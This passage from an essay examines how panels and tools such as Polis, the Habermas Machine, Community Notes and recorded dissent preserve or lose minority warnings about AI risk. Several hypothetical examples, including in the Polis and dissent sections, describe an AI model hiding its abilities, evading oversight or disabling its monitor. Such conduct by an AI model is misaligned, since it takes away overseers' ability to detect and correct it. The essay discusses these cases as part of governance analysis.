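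The choice of chairs probably helped keep it there. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also led the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, and several other chairs and vice-chairs had worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Because the chairs decided the text, their views on a disputed risk mattered more than those of the other thousand participants. A different set of experts could have read the same legal definition and kept discrimination.

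The limited extra work for large developers may also have helped. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had policies for testing models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, weapons and autonomous action, so requiring such tests added less to their work than a new programme on discrimination would have. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the large developers also had better access to the chairs, through separate workshops. But the final list departed from company policy in at least one area. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its own framework in April 2025, and three months later the code made it mandatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

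As in the draft European standard, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, even for the risks on the mandatory list. It must explain these criteria to the EU's AI Office and may not go ahead with a model that fails to meet them. The regulator can then examine the criteria, and the EU's scientific panel can raise an alert about a risk that a company has missed. But two developers can commit to controlling the same risk while accepting very different chances of disaster.

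The chairs could keep a requirement that a company disliked, but they couldn't make the company sign. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show that it complies in some other way. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes loss of control, the most disputed risk in the code. It declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, even though nobody doubts that the copyright problem exists.

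## Software that searches for common ground

The chairs of the EU code received comments from more than 1,000 participants and decided for themselves which to follow. Software can now do part of this work, using a published formula instead of a chair's judgment to determine how much agreement is enough. The details of the formula therefore affect which contested statements are kept.

### How Polis scores agreement

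Polis is an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*. An organiser asks a question, and participants submit short statements and vote on one another's by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to a statement, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic. The software maps people by how they voted and sorts them into two to five opinion groups. It then gives each statement a "group-aware consensus" score:

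$$C=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}$$

Here A is the number of people in group g who agreed with the statement, and N is the number in that group who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 make each fraction one half when nobody has voted. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees, so the score is roughly the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree.

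Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. A statement with 95 agreements in one group and 45 in the other scores (96/102) × (46/102), or about 0.42. A statement with 70 agreements in each group scores about 0.48, although both statements have 140 agreements in total. Even support across groups produces a higher score, so a large group can't get a statement a high score through its size alone.

The score also depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. If 990 people agree with a statement and the ten who disagree form their own group, the statement scores about 0.08. If those ten are split evenly between two groups of 500, it scores about 0.98. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, confirms in its explanation *Group Informed Consensus* that a small united group can block a high score and that the choice of groups can significantly change the result.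 Because the software sorts people by all their votes, those who share one unusual worry about AI but differ on everything else probably won't form a group.

A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does. If 60 people in each group of 100 agree that a model might hide its abilities and the other 40 pass because they don't know, the statement scores about 0.36, the same as if all 40 had disagreed. In the version Small and colleagues describe, the score also ignores importance, so a warning about catastrophe counts the same as a request for politeness. They planned to let participants mark statements as important to them.

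Participants may never see an unpopular statement. Polis shows new statements often at first, then favours those that attract agreement or help to tell the groups apart. How often it shows a statement depends on the square of the share of people who agree with it, so, other things being equal, one with 10% support is 64 times less likely to come up than one with 80%. If the first voters don't understand a warning, it may largely disappear before someone with relevant knowledge logs in.

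Polis can still find agreement on costly measures. In 2015 Taiwan used it to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants split into a group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance. The participants included Uber drivers and taxi drivers, but no company had a veto.

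Some users doubt that a list of popular statements is a consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial because its members saw no substantive connection between the statements the software had identified as shared. Two people may both support faster AI research and stricter testing without having considered what to do when one delays the other.

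### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to collect rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles for choosing between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered offensive or irrelevant. Participants cast 34 votes on average, about one for every eight statements that remained.

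The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement in each, not far below the 90% required at Asilomar. But the Asilomar organisers chose their threshold to test agreement, while the team's cut-off depended on how many ideas it wanted in the document.

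Two of the failed statements were opposites. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences, and the other, individual liberty above collective welfare. The team left both out because the opinion groups disagreed about them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Removing the two statements therefore didn't settle the dispute over liberty and the common good, and the trained model still had to answer questions that involved it.

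*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This is fair within each group, where a scattered minority of 10% could not stop a principle, but not between the two groups, because a large majority in one could not outweigh strong opposition in the other.

Severe risks are fairly well represented in the public's 75 principles, which include preferring answers that are less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity, and less likely to control or rule people. The organisers had supplied a seed statement about threats to humanity, but participants added their own about AI ruling or eradicating humans. As at Asilomar, people could agree to the wording without estimating how likely the danger was.

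The public constitution was less specific than Anthropic's, which had about a dozen principles on such dangers, including ones against the AI seeking power or copying itself. None of the 21 seed statements mentioned self-replication, so it may be missing because nobody raised it, not because the group dropped it. The final list also left out one seed statement that the organisers had tagged as relevant to existential risk, which said that the AI should obey the user. Participants may have had good reason to reject it, because an obedient AI would also obey a criminal.

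The process could not have produced a costly commitment from Anthropic. Participants considered how a chatbot should behave, so a demand that the company delay a release would have been off topic. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, says the moderators removed a proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI and to set it up to limit illegal uses.

### A machine that drafts the compromise

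Polis ranks sentences that people have already written, whereas the Habermas Machine writes new ones. Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has six steps:

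1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the system combines these predictions to choose which ones to show.
4. Participants rank the candidates they see, and the winner goes back to them for comment.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements.
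6. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best one and the earlier winner.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups each compared the machine's statements with those of a participant who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for each winning statement. The groups preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

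The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of comparisons, and a further experiment showed that this wasn't just because they saw it later. Discussion also moved people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge.

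Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the machine gave to minority opinions by using another language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

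These weights are encouraging, but they measure a statement's overall position, not which arguments it includes. If one of five people warns that a model could disable its monitor, the group statement could move towards that person's general view without mentioning the warning. Outside judges found no significant difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view.

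The team got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

Later critics have mostly questioned the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised with consensus as its goal. This is close to Estlund and Landemore's distinction between consensus as a goal and as an outcome. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up by the machine's developers, describes common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply.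 The developers say the machine's statements are proposals for people to approve or reject, not binding policy.

For AI safety, the machine's lack of fact-checking is a more serious problem. Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system gives participants no information. If all five members wrongly believe that monitors catch every escape attempt, the machine is not designed to correct them, because it selects statements it predicts they will endorse.

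### Community Notes and contested facts

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a much larger test of a rule that requires agreement between opposing groups. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the basic formula. It models the rating that user u gives to note n as

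$$r_{un}=\mu+h_u+i_n+f_u g_n$$

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings, and h adjusts for how generous or harsh the user generally is. The product of f and g is the part of the rating due to how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, i, is the note's general helpfulness, and X shows the note only if i reaches 0.4.

Suppose 80 raters on the left find a note helpful, 20 on the right don't, and the baseline is 0.2. The plain average is 0.8, but the left's average is 1 and the right's is 0, so the midpoint between the two sides is 0.5. In a simplified version of the model, the note's helpfulness is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is too low for the note to be shown. A note that 70% of each side found helpful would score 0.5 and be shown, even though its plain average is only 0.7.

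*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, examined 423,915 notes written on X between September 2025 and March 2026, including some by automated accounts. Fewer than one in ten appeared publicly, and political notes were less likely to appear than notes about celebrities.

| Author of the note | All notes shown | Political notes shown | Celebrity and entertainment notes shown |
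|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8.9% | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| AI | 18.0% | 15.8% | 22.2% |

Some notes stay hidden because raters disagree, but many never receive enough ratings. R Street also found a filter that holds back notes whose support comes mostly from one side, even if most ratings are positive. Some hidden notes are bad, so the low percentages don't measure how many useful corrections readers missed.

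Other studies found that notes on contested subjects receive worse ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) found lower helpfulness ratings for notes on political and scientific subjects. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that accurate notes were less likely to be rated helpful when the content was more polarising. It also reports that 91% of posts with proposed notes never got one rated helpful.

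*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear, while those on science and the economy were less likely to. Agreement on scientific notes may therefore be harder to reach but more likely to last.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that a conservative candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. One post got 4.6 million views. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI accounts submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim. X showed none of them, and a shortage of ratings wasn't the reason. Raters failed to agree even though they could look up the vote count, and they can't look up whether a forecast about AI is correct.

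X may have made the problem worse by rewarding agreement. From September 2022, volunteers' ability to write notes depended partly on how well their ratings matched the final outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial posts received relatively fewer notes. X also started showing notes to all users that November, so the rule may not explain the whole change. But established raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that some of them adapted to the rule. An AI safety panel that chose members by how often they had agreed with its past reports could lose dissenting experts in the same way.

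Requiring agreement between opposing groups makes it harder for a political faction to attach propaganda to an opponent's posts. ISD, which researches online extremism and disinformation, also finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. Showing every popular note would catch more falsehoods but might lose that trust.

### What publishing the divisive items can repair

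These tools could help decision-makers find frontier AI safeguards that both worried and sceptical experts accept. A regulator could use Polis to ask thousands of engineers which tests developers should run before a release, then see whether engineers who disagree about extinction risk support the same tests. A drafting group could use something like the Habermas Machine to get a compromise paragraph in seconds. The group would need to check that paragraph carefully, because a draft can win endorsement by replacing the disputed commitment with a vague phrase such as "critical concerns".

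Polis suits a scientific panel less well because it needs at least dozens of participants and tens of statements. With 40 members, the UN panel is near the lower limit, and a few votes could change the opinion groups. A high score would also mean only that both groups accepted a statement, whether or not the evidence supported it.

Publishing the divisive statements beside the agreed ones would recover some of the lost information. Suppose 95 of 100 worried experts and 20 of 100 sceptics agree that loss of control is plausible within ten years. The statement scores about 0.19 and would fail almost any cut-off. Printing it with both percentages would show readers that the risk is contested, which they couldn't learn if it were left out. The Computational Democracy Project says organisers usually take both kinds of statement to a further discussion among citizens, stakeholders or decision-makers.

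But the divisive items have to appear where people will use them. Huang and colleagues published their voting data and examples of the excluded statements, but trained the model only on the agreed principles. X likewise releases its hidden notes in a public dataset, but someone reading the false post doesn't see them. The IPCC's 2007 caveat about ice sheets was easier to find than either, but many people still used the 59 cm figure without it.

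Publication can't restore a warning that a moderator removed, that the question excluded or that nobody submitted. It can also mislead if the software showed a warning to only a few people, so organisers should publish the number of votes and passes as well as the score. For severe risks, organisers could show every proposed statement to all participants and ask separately how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what safeguard each would accept. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely could then still support preparing for it, instead of rejecting a statement that combines all three questions.

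Another option is to choose a set of statements that represents participants' opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on methods that guarantee this kind of representation. If a fifth of the experts shared a distinct view of loss of control, one statement in a list of five could express it, whether or not the other experts agreed. But a view held by only 2% would probably still be left out, however severe the danger it described.

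## Recorded dissent

A drafting group can also publish recorded dissent, in which a named or counted minority explains what it rejects in the adopted text and why. This gives a member who can't accept a sentence an alternative to blocking it, tolerating it or walking out. The group can then adopt a stronger warning than its most sceptical member would sign, or a milder one than its most worried member wants, and readers still learn that someone objected.

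### What a dissent has to contain

Suppose a panel of 40 adopts the sentence "Monitoring would probably detect a model that tried to evade oversight." Six members reject it because all the published tests used older models. The form of the recorded dissent determines what readers learn about this objection.

| What the panel prints | What readers learn about the objection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
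| "Some members disagree." | It exists |
| "Six of the 40 members disagree." | How common it was |
| "Six of the 40 members disagree, because the tests used older models." | Also what evidence might settle it |
| The same sentence with six names | Also whether the objectors are experts on monitoring, and who employs them |

The EU expert group's 2019 footnote on long-term risks was little more informative than "Some members disagree."

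Requiring dissenters to give reasons gives the other members something to answer. It also discourages dissent from people who merely dislike a conclusion, although a large company can pay someone to write reasons for it. A length limit on dissents stops one well-staffed member from attaching a rival report.

A footnote to the claim is harder to miss than an appendix, but it has little room for argument. The panel could print a one-line footnote and put the full reasons for the dissent in an appendix. Someone who copies the claim into a briefing may still leave out the footnote.

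The body also has to decide who may dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to an annual report drafted by a separate committee of experts. The council could also change the wording by a two-thirds vote. If it voted to soften a warning, the outvoted council members could record their objection in a footnote, but the experts who wrote the warning would need a separate right to do the same.

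### The climate panel's rule

The IPCC's governing principles require its member governments to make every effort to reach consensus. If they can't agree on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differing views on scientific questions go into the report itself, while those on policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting.

Austria used this right in 2007. The summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions stated that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 if carbon prices rose as high as $50 a tonne, although safety, weapons proliferation and waste remained constraints. A footnote to this statement recorded that Austria could not agree with it. The footnote gave no reason, so readers can't tell whether Austria doubted the 18% figure or opposed nuclear power.

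The IPCC handles scientists' disagreements differently. It tells its authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them. A chapter can therefore describe a dispute in the literature without attributing either side to one of its writers.

Neither rule would have helped much with the 2007 sea-level range, because its authors agreed to leave faster ice loss out of the total. Recording dissent can preserve only the objections that someone in the group raises.

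### Ireland's two notes

In February 2024 the UK government announced guiding principles for what became the *International AI Safety Report*. It said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for disputes:

1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the members of the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus on the content.
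2. If they fail, the chair makes the final decision.
3. The panel receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This right belongs only to the panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The procedures do not extend it to the scientists who write the report or to its senior advisers, and do not require a dissenter to give reasons or the chair to reply.

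The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published that May, has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, Seoighe objected that the tone was excessively negative and might give policymakers the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on them. In the second, Seoighe asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information. Seoighe also saw a significant omission in the lack of attention to human rights assessments, which can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system.

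These notes meet the definition of recorded dissent because they name the objector and explain the objection. But neither identifies a particular sentence, and they appear 35 pages after the start of the section on loss of control. A reader of that section can't tell whether Seoighe thought it exaggerated the danger or only disliked the general tone.

The other 31 members of the panel filed nothing, which is weak evidence that they agreed. The contributors wrote in the same report that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Suppose six of the 31 had a serious objection, and each had a 10% chance of filing it. The chance that none of them would file is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the procedures had required every member to return a form accepting the text or stating an objection, a lack of objections would have been much stronger evidence of agreement.

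The tone of the next edition was more likely to please Seoighe. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) added that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective most of the time. This may have been a response to the first note, but many other people had also commented, and the interim version had already stressed that nothing about AI's future was inevitable. On rights, the 2026 edition moved further from Seoighe's position, since its narrower scope left such concerns to other bodies.

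### Technical feedback only

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition has a section for differing views. The 2025 edition was the second version of the first report, so the 2024 procedures applied and panel members were entitled to have objections noted. For later reports, the procedures called for a review of the rules. In July 2025, during work on the second report, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page still said that dissenting views could be noted. It is unclear whether Bengio's team repeated the offer to the panel for the 2026 edition.

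The panel's role also seems to have narrowed. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy. The interim report had described an effort to reach consensus among the members. Taking part in such an effort without filing an objection arguably amounts to accepting the text, but giving only technical feedback does not, so members have no joint position to dissent from.

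This probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to keep nominees on the panel, but readers can no longer infer much from a member's silence. Members will also share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listing them. A member who doubted a central finding would therefore be promoting it without a printed reservation.

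A right to dissent doesn't help readers if an important objector chooses to leave without explanation. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues count nominees from 29 countries, but none from the United States, whose government declined to back that edition. Even a two-line dissent would have shown whether the government objected to the account of loss of control, to something else in the text, or to nothing in it.

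### Seventy-one separate opinions

The German parliament's inquiry into AI had the opposite problem. The Bundestag's *Executive Summary of the Final Report of the Study Commission* says that parliament set up the inquiry in June 2018 to develop joint recommendations for lawmakers. Its members were 19 politicians and 19 outside experts, who held 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. Their final report of October 2020 ran to about 800 pages and included 71 separate opinions and six replies to them, according to a guide by two members, Schröder and Röspel (2020).

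The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), an interim summary from the project group on the economy, records disagreement more briefly. One sentence in a footnote states that a minority would fund only AI that serves the common good, not AI as such. The objection is clear, but the footnote doesn't identify the minority or give its size.

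The members of the inquiry agreed on a lot even though they had the right to dissent. Schröder, a trade unionist, compared the final report with 21 demands from his union. He judged that it fully met 15, including a ban on autonomous weapons, partly met four, and failed to meet two, which were for state-funded part-time training and the protection of whistleblowers. This is one member's assessment, and he had some reason to present the inquiry as a success. It still counts against the fear that members who can dissent will stop looking for common ground.

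The inquiry was less useful on long-term risks. The common text stated that no existing AI came close to human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how close AI could come, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term. The inquiry therefore focused on specialised systems already in use or expected within a few years. Members have little text to dissent from on a subject that their group sets aside at the start.

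Seventy-one opinions are also too many for most readers. Schröder and Röspel wrote that it was hardly possible to keep track of the full report, and compiled a shorter selection for trade unionists, based partly on Schröder's own preferences. In a list that long, an objection to the wording of a training programme can easily look as serious as one to the treatment of a catastrophic risk. A panel that expects many dissents could ask each member to mark the one or two they consider most serious, and print those in the summary.

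### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A dissent can be named, well reasoned and correct, and still have little effect. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) called the evidence inadequate. It was not persuaded that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and it cited the Energy Department's technical experts, who thought the tubes poorly suited to that use.

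INR's dissent appeared at the end of the estimate's key judgments, with more detail in an annex. About ten days later, Congress authorised the use of force. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

Official inquiries identified several reasons why the dissent had so little influence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report found that the agencies had produced the estimate in less than three weeks. In the rush, they misplaced INR's comment that claims of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious", putting it in a box about the aluminium tubes, some 60 pages after the passage on uranium. President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. A White House official later told reporters that neither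 Bush nor his national security adviser had read the footnotes.

Most people never saw the classified estimate. The public version mentioned that some analysts thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't name the dissenting agencies. It also omitted the Air Force's dissent on whether Iraq's drones were meant to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The Senate committee noted that the dissenters on the tubes and the drones were widely regarded as the main experts on those subjects. Readers who saw only "some analysts" would naturally assume that the majority knew best.

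In a 2008 report, the committee also found that intelligence generally supported what Bush and other senior officials had said in speeches about a nuclear programme, but that the officials hadn't conveyed how much the agencies disagreed.

INR was more isolated than the technical evidence warranted. The Energy Department rejected the main argument about the tubes but still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. One of its analysts told the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, which reported in 2005, that the department hadn't wanted to deny the rebuilding just before a war. A reader who counted agencies would have found only one against the conclusion, even though the best-qualified experts had rejected the most important evidence for it.

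A better-placed dissent might not have prevented the war, because the administration had other arguments, including the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. That claim was also wrong, but INR didn't dissent from it. Here, too, recording dissent didn't protect against an error that everyone shared.

INR had more success when it could comment before publication. In early 2003 it reviewed a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's United Nations speech and flagged 38 claims as weak or unsupported. The drafters removed or changed 28 of them. The speech still made a false case, but INR's comments had a much larger effect than its printed dissent. The drafters had to deal with each objection to finish the speech, whereas readers of the estimate could ignore INR's view.

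For a report on AI, this suggests printing a dissent wherever the disputed claim appears, including in the summary and the press release. If the summary states that monitoring would probably catch a model trying to evade oversight, the same sentence could add that six of 40 members disagree. Politicians could still leave the dissent out of a speech, but they couldn't say it was hidden in an annex.

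### Dissent inside an agency

Some objections can't go into a public report because they rely on confidential information or concern an unannounced decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has an internal channel for these. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion" in writing. A panel of three, including one member chosen from the employee's suggestions, reviews the objection, and a senior manager decides what to do. The employee can appeal and ask the agency to make the file public.

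Employees typically use this procedure only a few times a year, although the agency has had thousands of staff. In 2013 Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion about an earthquake fault discovered near the reactors. Peck argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed that it met the earthquake requirements of its licence. The review panel disagreed, and the agency rejected Peck's appeal in 2014, but it had to explain in writing why it thought the plant could operate safely.

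An earlier case had a more mixed result. In the early 1990s the NRC engineer Joram Hopenfeld warned that the agency was allowing reactors to run with cracked steam generator tubes, which might fail in an accident. An independent advisory committee reviewed his objection in 2001. It found that several of his technical points deserved further work, but it did not call for urgent action. A delay of about ten years may be tolerable for slow wear, but it would make the procedure useless for an AI model due for release next month.

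Low use of a dissent channel doesn't show that employees have few objections, because they may resolve most disagreements informally or fear the consequences of filing. A 2018 study by NRC staff described colleagues who believed they had suffered reprisals, such as poorer performance ratings, for raising differing views. Those beliefs don't prove that managers retaliated, but they are enough to discourage other employees from filing.

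A similar channel could help with frontier AI. Someone who knows from confidential work that an unreleased model disabled its monitor can't describe this in a published dissent. They could describe it to a small review panel with the necessary clearance, and the public report could then state that the panel had received a serious objection and how the panel had responded. To be useful, the review would have to finish before the release, and the panel's members couldn't report to the manager whose decision is in dispute.

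### Objections to recording dissent

Opponents of a safeguard can use a dissent to delay it. A company that wants less regulation could quote Seoighe's complaint about the negative tone and leave out the request for more attention to human rights. Reporting how many members dissented makes this harder, because "one of 32 members" suggests a much less divided field than "experts disagree".

The threat of a dissent can also weaken the main text. If a chair badly wants a report with no dissents, each member can demand softer wording in return for not dissenting. The UK procedures reduce this pressure, because the chair decides the disputed points and members can add their notes afterwards. A fixed deadline for notes would also prevent an objector from delaying publication by continuing to write.

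Printing dissents may also make fringe views look as credible as well-supported ones. If 39 members accept a finding and one rejects it, giving both sides equal space would mislead readers. The IPCC's requirement of significant scientific or technical support is one possible filter. But a majority that decides which dissents have enough support could exclude the most important objection, and there may be little literature on a new danger. For a high-stakes risk, it seems safer to print every member's objection briefly, with the number of members who support it and a note of the relevant expertise. The note on expertise matters because the number alone would have misled readers about the aluminium tubes in 2002.

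Naming dissenters can harm them. A scientist nominated by a government may lose the position for contradicting its policy, and an employee of an AI company may lose their job. The panel could instead publish the number of dissenters and their reasons, while the secretariat keeps the names confidential. Readers then couldn't check the dissenters' expertise or financial interests. The secretariat could add a general description, such as "three members who test AI models", but in a small panel this might identify them.

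Finally, a majority may stop listening once the minority can record a dissent. Telling someone to put an objection in their dissent is an easy way to end an argument, and the mock juries that didn't need unanimity also tended to stop arguing early. It helps to invite dissents only after a full discussion and to require the majority to answer each one in print. The German inquiry published only six replies to its 71 separate opinions, so most of them probably went unanswered.

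A panel that reports regularly can also revisit old dissents. Each new edition of its report could list earlier objections, any new evidence about them, and whether the panel had changed its mind. Seoighe would then have learned why the 2026 report left human rights to others, and readers would gradually find out which dissenters tended to be right.

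## Votes and majority reports

A body that can vote can overrule an objector instead of softening a sentence to satisfy them. If it also publishes the count, it produces a majority report, which presents the text as the view of most members and gives the minority's size or reasons. Voting prevents a lone member from blocking or stalling. But the body may lose the cooperation of the outvoted members, which matters most when they are the ones who would have to change what they do. Governments have tried both consensus and voting on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human input.

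### Autonomous weapons in two forums

The older talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can stop a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

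The same year, Austria and other states took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

| Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, in committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025, full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions, and China abstained each time. The United States supported the first, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reported. In 2025 the United States and Israel also voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Even so, 93% of the states that took part that year supported the text, which would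 have met the 90% Asilomar threshold.

These large majorities produced little. The 2024 resolution led to informal talks in New York, which *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes as an attempt to advance slow-moving negotiations. States used the 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), to ask the convention's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations", but they only noted the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty. The majority therefore sent the subject back to the forum where Russia could block it.

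The sponsors may have kept the wording mild to hold a large majority together, just as negotiators of environmental agreements often seek everyone's consent even when their rules don't require it. The United States still voted against the resolution. On the same day, it also voted against a general resolution on military AI that passed by 167 votes to 5, so it probably objected to more than one phrase.

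### The 2026 review conference

By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed launching negotiations.

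The conference ended on 21 November without doing so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the week.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
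| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The commitment to negotiate and the reference to prohibitions both count as dropped. Russia reportedly rejected both phrases in the final hours. According to ABC News, leading developers of such weapons, including Russia and the United States, want more freedom to build them. The limits that the safeguard would place on these states therefore explain the result much better than uncertainty about the danger does.

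Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final bargaining took place behind closed doors, so Russian and American diplomats might describe their reasons differently. But other reports confirm the outcome. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a compromise that gives countries two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

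The case for the compromise is that the largest military powers are still taking part. The United States also made some concessions, since it had started the week by proposing five years of talks on optional guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". In September, the consensus process had also produced the shared definition, which states could use in a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

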